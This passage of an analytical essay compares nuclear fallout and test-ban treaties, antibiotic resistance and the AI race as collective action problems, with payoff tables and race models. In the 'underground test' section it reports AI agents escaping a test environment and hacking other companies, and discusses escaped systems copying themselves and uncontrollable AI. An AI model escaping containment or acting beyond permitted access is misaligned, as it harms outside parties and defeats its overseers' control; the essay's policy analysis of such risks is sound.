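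The ash also fell on 23 Japanese fishermen aboard the *Lucky Dragon*. Their boat was 14 miles outside the US Navy's declared danger area, and nobody had warned them of a test. The Navy had drawn the area to keep out spies, without basing it on health risks. Afterwards it made the area ten times larger, closing much of the ocean to Japanese fishing crews. One of the fishermen, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of liver disease, which the radiation may have aggravated. The United States paid his widow 1 million yen, then worth $2,800, and the Japanese government $2 million for losses from Bravo and other tests.

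Having to pay for harm can make an actor take it into account, but these payments did little to change American incentives. They came late and depended on what was diplomatically convenient. Islanders exposed to Bravo waited until the mid-1960s for any compensation. The payments also covered only harm that people could trace to a particular test, and nobody paid for the fallout that spread around the world.

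India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea in a secret memorandum that April. They believed that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and that the Soviet Union could catch up by breaking a moratorium. They wrote that the political benefits would be "fleeting" and the military disadvantages "far-reaching". American AI labs now make much the same argument about China.

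The Joint Chiefs' argument concerns cheating. It gives no reason to reject a halt that both sides could check.

### Baby teeth and the first moratorium

Scientists and parents worried about strontium-90 found a way to measure it in children's milk teeth. In 1958 a citizens' committee in St Louis, advised by scientists at Washington University, began asking families to send in the teeth. Milk teeth take up strontium while they form, so the amount in each tooth reflects how much was in the food supply around the time the child was born. The physician Louise Reiss directed the Baby Tooth Survey in its early years. Children received a badge in return for their teeth, and the organisers collected about 300,000 teeth over 12 years.

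In 1961 Reiss published the first results in *Science*, showing that strontium-90 had risen in children born during the early and mid-1950s. Later work found about 50 times as much in children born in 1963 as in those born in 1950. The survey measured exposure and did not show that anyone had become ill. It mattered politically because it made an invisible and distant risk local. Parents could object to fallout in their own children's teeth without a model of worldwide cancer deaths.

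By then the main testing countries had already tried to stop. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. The United States and Britain continued through the summer and then suspended testing on 31 October, when the three countries opened talks in Geneva. The Soviet Union stopped after two more explosions in early November. The three countries signed no agreement, but none of them tested for almost three years. France, which was not part of the arrangement, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in 1960.

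On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb two days later and ran more than 50 tests in just over two months. One of them, at 50 megatons, remains the largest man-made explosion. The speed of the series showed that Soviet scientists had been preparing during the moratorium. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the following April.

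The moratorium may have done little to reduce total testing, because countries rushed to finish tests before it began and caught up on delayed ones after it ended. The four years with the greatest explosive yield were 1962, 1961, 1958 and 1954. Tests in 1961 and 1962 released more than half the energy from all atmospheric tests.

The Soviet Union resumed testing while the United States was still holding back. A prisoner's dilemma would explain this, since Soviet leaders apparently preferred testing alone to a joint halt. But a distrustful player in a stag hunt might have done the same, and Soviet officials could point to reasons for distrust. France had conducted tests, which they said helped the whole Western alliance, and President Eisenhower had announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume. In either game, if anyone can end a pause without notice,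 the side that secretly prepares to end it gains an advantage.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

Negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1955 but could not agree on how to verify it. A distant seismograph could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Soviet leaders regarded inspections as a cover for spying. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union was offering three.

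The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty they signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963. The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Negotiations took less than two weeks. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect that October.

The treaty's full text, printed in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, has only five articles. The treaty allows underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that sets them off. A member can leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty has no provision for inspectors, an international monitoring body or penalties.

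The Partial Test Ban Treaty could do without on-site inspections because outsiders can detect a nuclear explosion in the open air. American aircraft had detected the first Soviet test in 1949 by collecting its debris over the Pacific. Instruments on the ground could pick up the pressure wave, and days after the treaty took effect in 1963, the United States launched the first of its Vela satellites, which were designed to detect nuclear explosions. A member that cheated could expect its rivals to find out and resume testing.

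The pasture example helps show why this bargain succeeded when a complete ban had failed. In that example, each of ten actors gains 3 from an act that does 10 units of harm, spread evenly among all ten. Suppose each actor can also choose a clean version of the act, which does no shared harm but brings a gain of only 1.5 because digging deep shafts is slow and expensive.

| Agreement among all ten | Result for each | Extra gain from cheating with the dirty version |
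|---|---|---|
| No agreement, and all use the dirty version | −7 | None |
| Complete ban | 0 | +2 |
| Clean version only | +1.5 | +0.5 |

Every actor prefers the partial ban to a complete one. The partial ban also reduces the temptation to cheat by three-quarters, because an actor that cheats forgoes the 1.5 it would gain from the clean version. If it would lose more than 0.5 by being caught, it does better to comply. But an actor that switched to the clean version alone would lose 1.5 in gains and reduce the harm to itself by only 1, so the group still needs an agreement.

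The example counts only fallout as harm. It leaves out the danger that comes from both sides getting better bombs.

Public pressure and scientific evidence also helped. UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016) credits UNSCEAR's first report with providing the scientific grounds for the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both governments, and it is hard to say whether worry about fallout would have been enough to produce the treaty without the crisis.

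### What the treaty changed

The three original members almost certainly obeyed the ban on open-air tests, but some of their underground tests leaked. Thirty-two explosions at the Nevada site released radioactive material beyond its boundaries, and in 1965 a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan sent debris as far as Japan. American diplomats asked for an explanation, and Soviet diplomats made similar complaints about American leaks. Both governments treated the leaks as accidents and stayed in the treaty.

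The most serious suspected violation of the ban on open-air tests came in September 1979, when a Vela satellite recorded a double flash like that of a nuclear explosion over the ocean south of Africa. A White House panel concluded that it was probably not a bomb. Many intelligence analysts thought it was, and suspected Israel or South Africa, or the two together. Both had joined the treaty. Governments never settled the case, so detection was not always conclusive even for explosions in the air.

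France and China refused to join the Partial Test Ban Treaty. France continued atmospheric tests until 1974, mostly in Polynesia, and China ran 22 between 1964 and 1980. Chinese tests accounted for most of the new strontium-90 in the northern hemisphere from 1968 on, and French tests accounted for most of it in the southern hemisphere from 1968 to 1976. Both countries were free riders on the others' restraint, because they got cleaner air and their rivals had given up a cheap method of testing.

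France and China still tested in the atmosphere after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but their programmes were too small to return fallout to the levels of the early 1960s. Australia and New Zealand put pressure on France by taking it to the International Court of Justice in 1973. The French government then declared that it would move its tests underground, and the court ruled in 1974 that France's public statements were binding.

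The arms race continued after the treaty. UNSCEAR counts 1,876 underground tests, more than three times the number in the atmosphere, though their total yield was only about a fifth as large. The United States ran more tests after 1963 than before. The Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. President Kennedy had promised the military an active underground programme and a standing ability to resume atmospheric tests in order to win the Senate's support for the treaty.

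Critics of the partial ban thought it removed the strongest reason for ordinary people to care about testing, and they may have been right. Protests faded once strontium levels in milk fell, and the comprehensive ban promised in the treaty's preamble took another 33 years. But given the quarrel over inspections, the alternative in 1963 was probably more years of heavy atmospheric testing like 1962, not a comprehensive ban. The treaty worked as a remedy for fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

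### Testing in 2025 and 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. 188 countries have signed it and 179 have ratified it, the latest of them recently, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). It isn't in force because it still needs ratification by nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Most nuclear powers have nevertheless stopped testing. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. North Korea, the only country to test this century, last did so in 2017, as Hall (2026) notes in *30 years later*.

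That restraint has weakened. On 30 October 2025, President Trump said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Russia also threatened to resume testing. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. A day later, the United States accused China of secretly testing a bomb in June 2020, according to *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood).

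The evidence for that accusation is thin. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty's monitoring network detected two tremors 12 seconds apart, but the network can reliably identify only explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more, and these were far smaller. Norwegian seismologists found a signal that could have come from either an explosion or an earthquake. China denies the charge and calls it a pretext for American tests.

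American officials say China muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. In salt, this can make an explosion look 70 times smaller. In hard rock, like that at China's test site, the factor is about 20 to 40, so a 300-ton explosion would look like one of 8 to 15 tons. Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the US government has since set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to detect such tests.

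On-site inspections could help settle such disputes, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force. Even so, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a practice inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball said that no state was openly testing as of 9 October 2026.

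The United States probably has more to lose than its rivals if testing resumes, because it has carried out more than half of all nuclear explosions and has the data from them. Losey (2025) cites experts who expected other countries to follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. The Joint Chiefs argued in 1954 that the leader would lose its advantage if testing stopped. But a halt that everyone observes can also preserve that advantage, which is one reason for a leader to want a halt and for the countries behind it to refuse.

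### An underground test for AI

The nuclear powers could accept the 1963 treaty because they could still test underground, which gave them most of what they wanted. An equivalent for AI would let labs keep competing without putting everyone else at risk. The closest candidate is containment, in which a lab trains and tests its most capable models on computers with no connection to the outside world.

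Labs already try to contain AI systems during testing, but containment sometimes fails. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies. The incident resembles a leak of radioactive gas from an underground nuclear test, with two differences. The gas does not look for a way out, as an AI system can, and it becomes weaker as it spreads. An escaped AI system might keep acting and copy itself to other machines.

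Containment also takes away more of the benefit of AI than of nuclear testing. A weapons laboratory wants information from a test, and an underground explosion supplies most of it. The military can then benefit from having the bomb without using it. An AI lab makes its money by connecting a model to customers' email, code and bank accounts, so a permanently sealed model would earn it very little. The lab could still use that model to design a better one, but many people who worry about AI consider this the most dangerous use.

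The fallout analogy fits some AI harms better than others. Fallout was a by-product of testing that engineers could separate from what governments wanted. Break-ins by badly contained AI agents are also a by-product, and a rule requiring better containment could reduce them without ending the competition. The fear that a lab will build a system nobody can control is different, because that danger comes from the capability the labs are competing to create. Its nuclear counterpart is the world's nuclear arsenal, which kept growing for more than two decades after the tests moved underground.

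Breaches of an AI containment rule would also be harder to detect. A bomb in the open air produces a flash, a pressure wave and debris that other countries can detect without permission. Outsiders can see a large data centre, but not whether its operators have sealed off the model inside. Such a rule would therefore need the inspections that negotiators avoided in 1963.

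## Antibiotic overuse

Each course of antibiotics favours the bacteria that the drug can't kill, which makes later courses, including other people's, slightly less likely to work. Doctors can't separate this effect from the treatment, whereas engineers could get rid of most of the fallout from a nuclear test by moving it underground.

In 1900, infectious diseases killed 797 of every 100,000 Americans, according to *The Economics of Antibiotic Resistance* (McDonnell, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024). Vaccines and better hygiene had cut the rate to 283 by the late 1930s, before doctors first gave patients penicillin in 1941. By 1980 it was 36. Surgeons and cancer doctors also depend on antibiotics, because many of their treatments leave patients open to infection.

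### How bacteria become resistant

A large population of bacteria often includes a few mutants that can survive a particular drug. Without the drug, they have no advantage, and many grow a little more slowly than the rest. A dose kills the susceptible bacteria, and the survivors multiply with less competition. Their descendants inherit the resistance, so the next dose kills a smaller share.

Bacteria can evolve resistance quickly. In one laboratory experiment, *E. coli* spread across bands of increasingly concentrated trimethoprim, a common antibiotic. Within 11 days, some survived 3,000 times the concentration that was enough to kill the original strain.

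Bacteria can also become resistant to a drug they have never been exposed to. Many resistance genes sit on plasmids, small loops of DNA that one bacterium can copy into another, sometimes of a different species. One such gene, mcr-1, protects bacteria against colistin, a drug doctors save for infections that almost nothing else can treat. Scientists first reported it in 2016. They have since found it on every continent except Antarctica, in *E. coli*, *Salmonella* and several other kinds of bacteria, according to *Occurrence of mcr-1 and mcr-2 colistin resistance genes in porcine Escherichia coli*. A gene that spreads among pigs on one continent can therefore end up in a hospital patient on another.

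### Who gains and who pays

McDonnell and colleagues describe effective antibiotics as a common pool that shrinks with use and grows with new drugs. A patient who takes antibiotics for a sore throat gets a chance of recovering sooner, while nearly all the harm from added resistance falls on other people, many of them in the future. In the pasture example's terms, the patient's share of the harm, h/N, is close to zero, so even a tiny gain makes taking the drug worthwhile for the patient.

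Doctors have their own reasons to prescribe antibiotics. Identifying an infection by growing bacteria in a laboratory takes one to three days, and patients want treatment immediately. Some health systems also pay doctors more when they prescribe more. In the United States in 2015, about 43% of antibiotic prescriptions outside hospital wards were inappropriate or had no documented justification, according to *Analyzing antimicrobial resistance as a series of collective action problems* (Weldon, Liddell and colleagues, 2024).

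Farms use more than 70% of the antibiotics that matter for human medicine. Farmers use them to treat sick animals, to prevent disease in healthy ones, and to make animals grow faster. American meat costs only 1% to 2% more to produce without antibiotics, but a farmer who gives them up alone bears that cost while competitors don't. Many governments have banned antibiotics as growth promoters, but farmers then used similar amounts and said they were for prevention.

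Researchers disagree about how much farm use harms people. Jia and Ma (2026), in *Antibiotic resistance, drug prices, and entry*, cite a 2020 study that found that human prescriptions were the main determinant of resistance, even after accounting for use in animals.

Jia and Ma built a two-period model of how the market for a drug affects resistance. The more patients take the drug in the first period, the more treatment costs in the second. Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit of treatment falls evenly from 1 for the sickest patient to 0 for the healthiest. The drug costs nothing to supply in the first period, and its cost in the second is half the share of patients who took it in the first.

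| Market | Patients treated, first period | Patients treated, second period | Later cost per treatment | Total benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing sellers | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Single seller | 40% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Best possible | 67% | 67% | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Competition drives the initial price down to zero, so even people who barely benefit take the drug. A single seller limits sales because resistance would reduce its later profits, but it also charges so much that many sick people go without. In this example, its patients and shareholders together are worse off than under competition, despite the lower resistance. The result could be reversed with different numbers.

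A single seller can reach the best outcome if it charges a fixed fee and supplies the drug according to need. Patients then gain nothing overall, because the fee equals the whole benefit they get from the drug.

### Paying for drugs that stay on the shelf

A new antibiotic is often most useful if doctors hardly prescribe it. Hospitals reserve it for infections that older drugs can't cure, which slows resistance and gives everyone a form of insurance. A company paid per pill earns almost nothing for that insurance. Its patent typically expires about ten years after launch, while a good antibiotic can stay useful for decades, as penicillin has.

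McDonnell and colleagues cite an estimate that a new antibiotic needs to earn its developer about $3.1 billion, or $310 million a year for a decade. That is a modest sum for the industry, since 48 drugs each brought in more than that in 2021 alone. Yet bacterial infections, which cause 15.7% of deaths worldwide, were the subject of fewer than 1.8% of the mid- and late-stage drug trials recruiting patients in August 2023. Regulators approved 12 new antibiotics between 2017 and 2021, and 10 of them belonged to classes that bacteria had already begun to resist.

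Britain has tried to solve this with a subscription. The government pays a company a fixed annual sum for access to a new antibiotic, up to £200 million over ten years, regardless of how much doctors prescribe. Hospitals still pay for each course, to discourage overuse, but that money goes back to the National Health Service instead of the company.

Britain's payment covers only about 8% of the $3.1 billion target. If the United States and the European Union paid the same share of their national incomes, they would add $2.2 billion and $1.4 billion, enough to pass the target. But a new drug can help patients in countries that didn't pay for it, so each government would rather let the others pay.

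### The death toll

The most detailed global estimates come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project. In *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024) estimated that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021. This is how many fewer people would have died if ordinary drugs had worked against every resistant infection. They estimated that resistant infections played a part in 4.71 million deaths, including those 1.14 million. Many of the 4.71 million might have died even if the drugs had worked, so the smaller figure is a better measure of the harm from resistance.

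Naghavi and colleagues forecast that direct deaths from antibiotic resistance will rise steeply, to 1.91 million in 2050. The total from 2025 to 2050 would be more than 39 million, according to the University of Oxford (2024). Their forecast for 2050 is far below that of a 2014 review for the British government, which was 7.5 million deaths a year by then. Much of the increase they forecast comes from an ageing population. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five and rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over.

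The GRAM figures depend on statistical models, which estimate results for countries with little or no data. The figures may be too low for some places. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* reports that a study that followed 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries found resistance accounted for a far larger share of deaths from severe hospital infections than models had suggested.

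One in six laboratory-confirmed infections in the World Health Organization (WHO) surveillance system was resistant to antibiotics in 2023, according to PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025). *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* reports that resistance rose between 2018 and 2023 in more than 40% of the combinations of bacteria and drugs that WHO monitors. However, 48% of countries sent in no data for 2023, and about half of those that did lacked the systems to produce reliable figures.

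### Too few antibiotics

Each course of antibiotics takes something from the common pool, but it can also benefit other people, because a patient who recovers quickly from a bacterial infection has less time to pass it on. McDonnell and colleagues count this as a positive externality, which is largest where infections are common and medicine is scarce. Whether a course harms other people on balance therefore depends on who takes it. Antibiotics taken for a cold only do harm, since a virus causes it, but a course that cures a contagious bacterial infection may do other people more good than harm.

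This makes antibiotics harder to tax than carbon, where one price suits every tonne. A flat tax on antibiotics could deter a poor family with a dangerously ill child before it deterred a richer patient with a cold.

Lack of treatment also kills more people than resistance does. Weldon and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.7 million people die each year from infections that existing drugs could treat, five times as many as resistance killed directly in 2021. In the GRAM forecasts, better care for severe infections and wider access to antibiotics would prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. New drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, a group that includes *E. coli*, would prevent 11.1 million.

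Antibiotic stewardship, the effort to limit antibiotics to patients who need them, may save fewer lives than its supporters hope, at least at first. In *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, Singer and colleagues (2026) used data from 114 countries to estimate that a 10% cut in antibiotic use would prevent about 38,000 deaths from resistance worldwide each year. That is about 3% of deaths directly attributable to resistance and 0.5% of all deaths from bacterial disease.

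The estimate relies on comparisons between countries, which can't prove that lower use caused lower resistance, and little of the data came from poor countries. It also doesn't show how much restraint now would help patients decades later. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a fall in total use as success, since a country could achieve one by denying drugs to people who need them.

### Nine problems instead of one

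Weldon and colleagues think the usual comparison with Hardin's pasture covers only one part of the subject. They identify nine separate collective action problems, of five types:

| Type of problem | Where it arises | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Commons dilemma | Using existing drugs | Each user gains by using them freely |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Developing new drugs; developing tests and other treatments | Everyone waits for someone else to pay |
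| Weakest link | Access to drugs; access to tests and other treatments; tracking resistance; preventing infection | Some countries can't afford their part |
| Pure coordination | Choosing common standards for data | Countries record resistance in different ways |
| Stag hunt | Switching to those standards | A country may pay to switch while others don't |

In a volunteer's dilemma, one contribution is enough for everybody. Weldon and colleagues give an example in which a resource is worth 5 to each player and the volunteer gives up 1. A player gets 5 if someone else volunteers, 4 by volunteering, and 0 if nobody does. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects nobody else to volunteer should do so. Governments can make volunteering easier by sharing the burden.

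Resistant bacteria cross borders, so poor infection control in one country can endanger patients elsewhere. In a weakest-link problem like this, a penalty would do little good if the country lacks the money for laboratories and clean water, but help from richer countries might work.

Recent WHO survey results fit this diagnosis. *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050* (Shetty, 2026) reports that 183 of 194 countries responded. Nearly nine in ten had a national plan against resistance, up from about four in ten in 2017, but only 42 countries were funding, carrying out and monitoring theirs. The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) adds that just 36% had a national laboratory able to test for resistance in all the bacteria and fungi that WHO monitors. Lack of money can't be the whole explanation, though, since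 a government may have the funds but prefer to spend them on something else.

### China's colistin ban

If resistant bacteria grow more slowly than others when no drug is present, resistance should decline once people stop using the drug. China tested this with colistin, which its farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The discovery of the resistance gene mcr-1 raised fears that farm use would make this last-resort medicine ineffective. The government announced in November 2016 that it would end the use of colistin for growth, and Wang, Xu and colleagues date the formal ban to 30 April 2017 in *Changes in colistin resistance and mcr-1 abundance in Escherichia coli*. The ban removed more than 24,000 tonnes of colistin from Chinese farming, according to UKRI's *Bacterial resistance findings prompts China ban on animal feed antibiotic*.

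*Clinical Impact of Colistin Banning in Food Animal on mcr-1-Positive Enterobacteriaceae* collects results from before and after the ban:

- On one large pig farm, the prevalence of mcr-1 fell from 86.4% to 5.6%.
- In hospitals across 24 major Chinese cities, the share of people carrying gut bacteria with the gene fell from 14.3% in 2016 to 6.3% in 2019.

The decline was smaller in poultry. Counts in *Mobile Colistin Resistance (mcr) Gene-Containing Organisms in Poultry Sector* show that about 19% of *E. coli* samples carried mcr-1 before the ban and 12% afterwards.

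These comparisons have no control group, so something else could have caused part of the change. But the timing supports the ban as the main cause. *Prevalence of mcr-1 in Colonized Inpatients, China, 2011–2019* found that the gene became less common in hospital patients within a month of the ban, after years of increase. In 2019 it was still more common than in 2011–2013, perhaps because China had approved colistin for human patients in January 2017. The ban also did little to reduce resistance to unrelated drugs, according to *Withdrawal of Colistin Reduces Incidence of mcr-1-Harboring IncX4-Type Plasmids*.

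China acted without waiting for a treaty, and its own hospital patients were among the first to benefit. By contrast, most of the benefit of cutting carbon dioxide emissions goes to other countries. Antibiotic resistance crosses borders too, but enough of it seems to stay close to where people use the drugs for a large country to gain from acting alone.

### Antibiotics and AI

Writers on AI seem to have paid less attention to antibiotics than to climate change or the arms race, though one index scores the comparison. With antibiotics and AI, but not with fallout, the useful part of the product is also the dangerous part. For example, an AI model that can find software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them.

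Regulators can count the antibiotics a farm buys, but they struggle to tell whether the farmer wants to prevent disease or speed up growth. Similarly, an AI company can see that a customer is looking for software flaws without knowing why. Strict limits would also stop some good uses. Withholding antibiotics kills people, and strict limits on AI could too if they delayed the cures that Amodei hopes for.

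Billions of people take antibiotics or eat meat from animals treated with them, and no government can monitor every prescription. By contrast, a common rule for AI would need to cover only a handful of labs.

But each lab has more to lose from restraint than a patient or farmer does, because rivals could take its market. Patients don't take antibiotics to get ahead of other patients, and giving up antibiotics raises an American farmer's production costs by only 1% to 2%.

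Jia and Ma's single seller also has a reason for restraint that an AI lab may lack. Resistance reduces the value of the drug the seller will sell later, so the seller bears some of the future harm as lost profit. An AI lab without competitors would have less reason to rush, but it could still ignore harm to people who aren't its customers.

Antibiotics usually fail one drug at a time, and often in one kind of bacteria before another. That gives doctors time to switch drugs and governments time to act. Scientists reported mcr-1, a gene that makes bacteria resistant to colistin, in 2016. China banned colistin as a growth promoter in 2017, and by 2019 far fewer people carried bacteria with the gene. Governments could respond in the same way to some AI harms, such as a rise in fraud or minor computer break-ins. They could not do so if the first serious failure were a system that nobody could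 stop.

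## The AI race: shared risk plus a prize for coming first

Labs racing to build advanced AI share the risk of a catastrophe, much as countries share the harm from emissions. But the labs also compete for a prize, most of which may go to whoever builds advanced AI first. Countries don't win a prize like this by burning coal early, so the comparison with pollution can explain only part of the race. Economists have tried to work out how large that part is.

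### An early model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind losing, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

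Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the disaster risk is 1 − μ/(en). With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five, and halving the enmity between two teams reduces their risk to zero.

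Information makes this race more dangerous. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. Learning that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team a reason to take more risk. This result depends on the teams choosing their safety levels once, with no chance to respond when a rival lowers its own.

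### Three labs and a takeoff period

A newer model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), separates the shared risk from the prize. It covers three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5% of its computing power into safety research, chooses how much to put into capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. At full speed, each lab puts 50% into capability research and the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

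The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. In Gan's model, labs create hazard by running dangerous systems and by training stronger ones, while a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. Slowing down gives safety researchers more time, but it also keeps everyone exposed to existing systems for longer. With Gan's baseline numbers, the extra safety research matters more, so delay reduces the total risk.

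Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the payoff of every lab. Five other quantities determine how fast the labs go:

- N is the number of labs, which is 3 in the baseline.
- r is the discount rate, or what a lab loses by waiting a month longer for its payoff. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
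- κ (kappa) is the contest sensitivity, which measures how much a head start helps. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ). At Gan's value of 0.075, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third.
- π is the prize share, the part of the industry's final value that goes only to the winner. Gan assumes 50% and divides the other half equally, so the winner ends up with two-thirds of the total and each loser with a sixth.
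- V is the value of a month, the amount of cumulative hazard that disappears if all the labs take one month longer. A V of 1% means that the month lowers H by 0.01.

If κ is zero, the prize is a lottery that speed doesn't help anyone win. Each lab is then like an ordinary polluter, and goes too fast only because others bear most of the risk it adds. If κ is very large, the first lab to arrive is almost certain to win, and the contest is winner-take-all. Gan's baseline lies between these extremes.

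### When labs accept another month

Suppose a common rule delays all three labs by a month. Each lab's expected payoff rises by V, because the payoff is more likely to survive, and falls by r, because it comes later. The delay doesn't change any lab's odds of winning. The labs gain from the delay if V ≥ r.

Now suppose each lab decides for itself and there is no prize for coming first. A lab that waits alone removes only the hazard from its own work, V/N, but still gives up r. It waits if V/N ≥ r, which means V ≥ Nr. This is the same as the pasture condition, with V as the harm and r as the gain.

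A prize for speed adds another loss from waiting. When all labs are level, a month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). With Gan's numbers, the chance drops from 33.3% to about 31.7%. The prize is worth 1.5 times a lab's expected payoff, so the drop reduces that payoff by 2.5%. In general, this loss is κ(N − 1)π/N. A racing lab therefore waits only if V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or equivalently V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

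In the baseline, V grows as labs speed up. Labs slow down when V is above the level they require and speed up when it is below, so their speed settles where V equals that level.

| Who decides | Condition for waiting another month | V required, per month | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all labs | V ≥ r | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
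| Each lab, with no contest | V ≥ Nr | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab, racing | V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

Under restraint, even a research share as small as 0.06% is eventually enough to finish, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. For the same reason, halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays arrival only from 18 months to about 22 months. If the labs could agree to delay by no more than a year, the best common rule would still leave a 47% risk.

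The prize also makes an agreement harder to keep. Suppose all three labs are moving at the pace of the common rule, where V is 0.25%. A lab that secretly arrives a month early gains 0.25% by not waiting and 2.5% from better odds of coming first, and bears 0.08% in extra hazard, for a net gain of 2.67%. Without the prize, the net gain would be 0.17%, so the prize makes cheating by a month about 16 times as profitable.

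However, the labs would lose less by keeping the agreement than one might expect. One of them would still win the prize, so their only loss as a group would be the delay. Countries that cut emissions have to replace the energy, whereas labs that slow down together give up an advantage that they could not all have had.

Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, so it doesn't count patients who would benefit from earlier cures or people outside the labs who would die in a catastrophe. A lab bears a third of the three labs' losses but a tiny share of the world's, so counting those deaths would make the externality much larger. In the baseline, though, the common rule already cuts the risk to 6%, so a stricter rule could cut it by at most 6 percentage points more.

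### What the result depends on

The 75% risk is an assumption. Gan took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the upper end of a range.

Gan also chose κ rather than measuring it in a market, setting it so that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. At that speed V is 8.3% a month. Discounting and the externality together account for only 0.75%, so the prize has to account for the rest. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if labs knew the risk was 75% and raced anyway. Labs might instead race because they think the risk is much lower.

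The share of the danger due to the prize also depends on whether one first removes the prize or makes labs count the full hazard they add. Removing the prize first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab instead keeps competing but counts all the hazard its own research adds, not just a third of it, labs wait if V is at least 2.75% a month, and the risk falls to 33%. Removing the prize after that closes only the last 39% of the gap.

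The answers differ because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the harm needs three times as much hazard reduction to offset any private loss, including the loss of a head start. The average over both orders is 65%, but the separate results may be more useful to a policymaker. Making labs bear the full hazard they impose on one another, as a carbon tax does for emitters, would remove more than half of the gap even if the prize stayed the same.

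At an assumed risk of 25%, the prize matters less. Racing labs are then willing to wait for 1.7% a month instead of 8.3%, and the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, to about 4%. Removing the prize achieves 69% of that reduction if it is removed before the externality and 20% if it is removed after it. The average is 44%, so the externality is the larger part of the problem.

If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, the model can explain the race without a prize for coming first. When labs spend half their computing power on research, V is 0.63% a month at a risk of 10% and 0.31% at a risk of 5%. Both figures are above the 0.25% threshold at which a shared delay is worthwhile, but below the 0.75% threshold at which a lab would wait on its own. Labs would therefore go at least this fast even without a prize, although all of them would gain by slowing down together.

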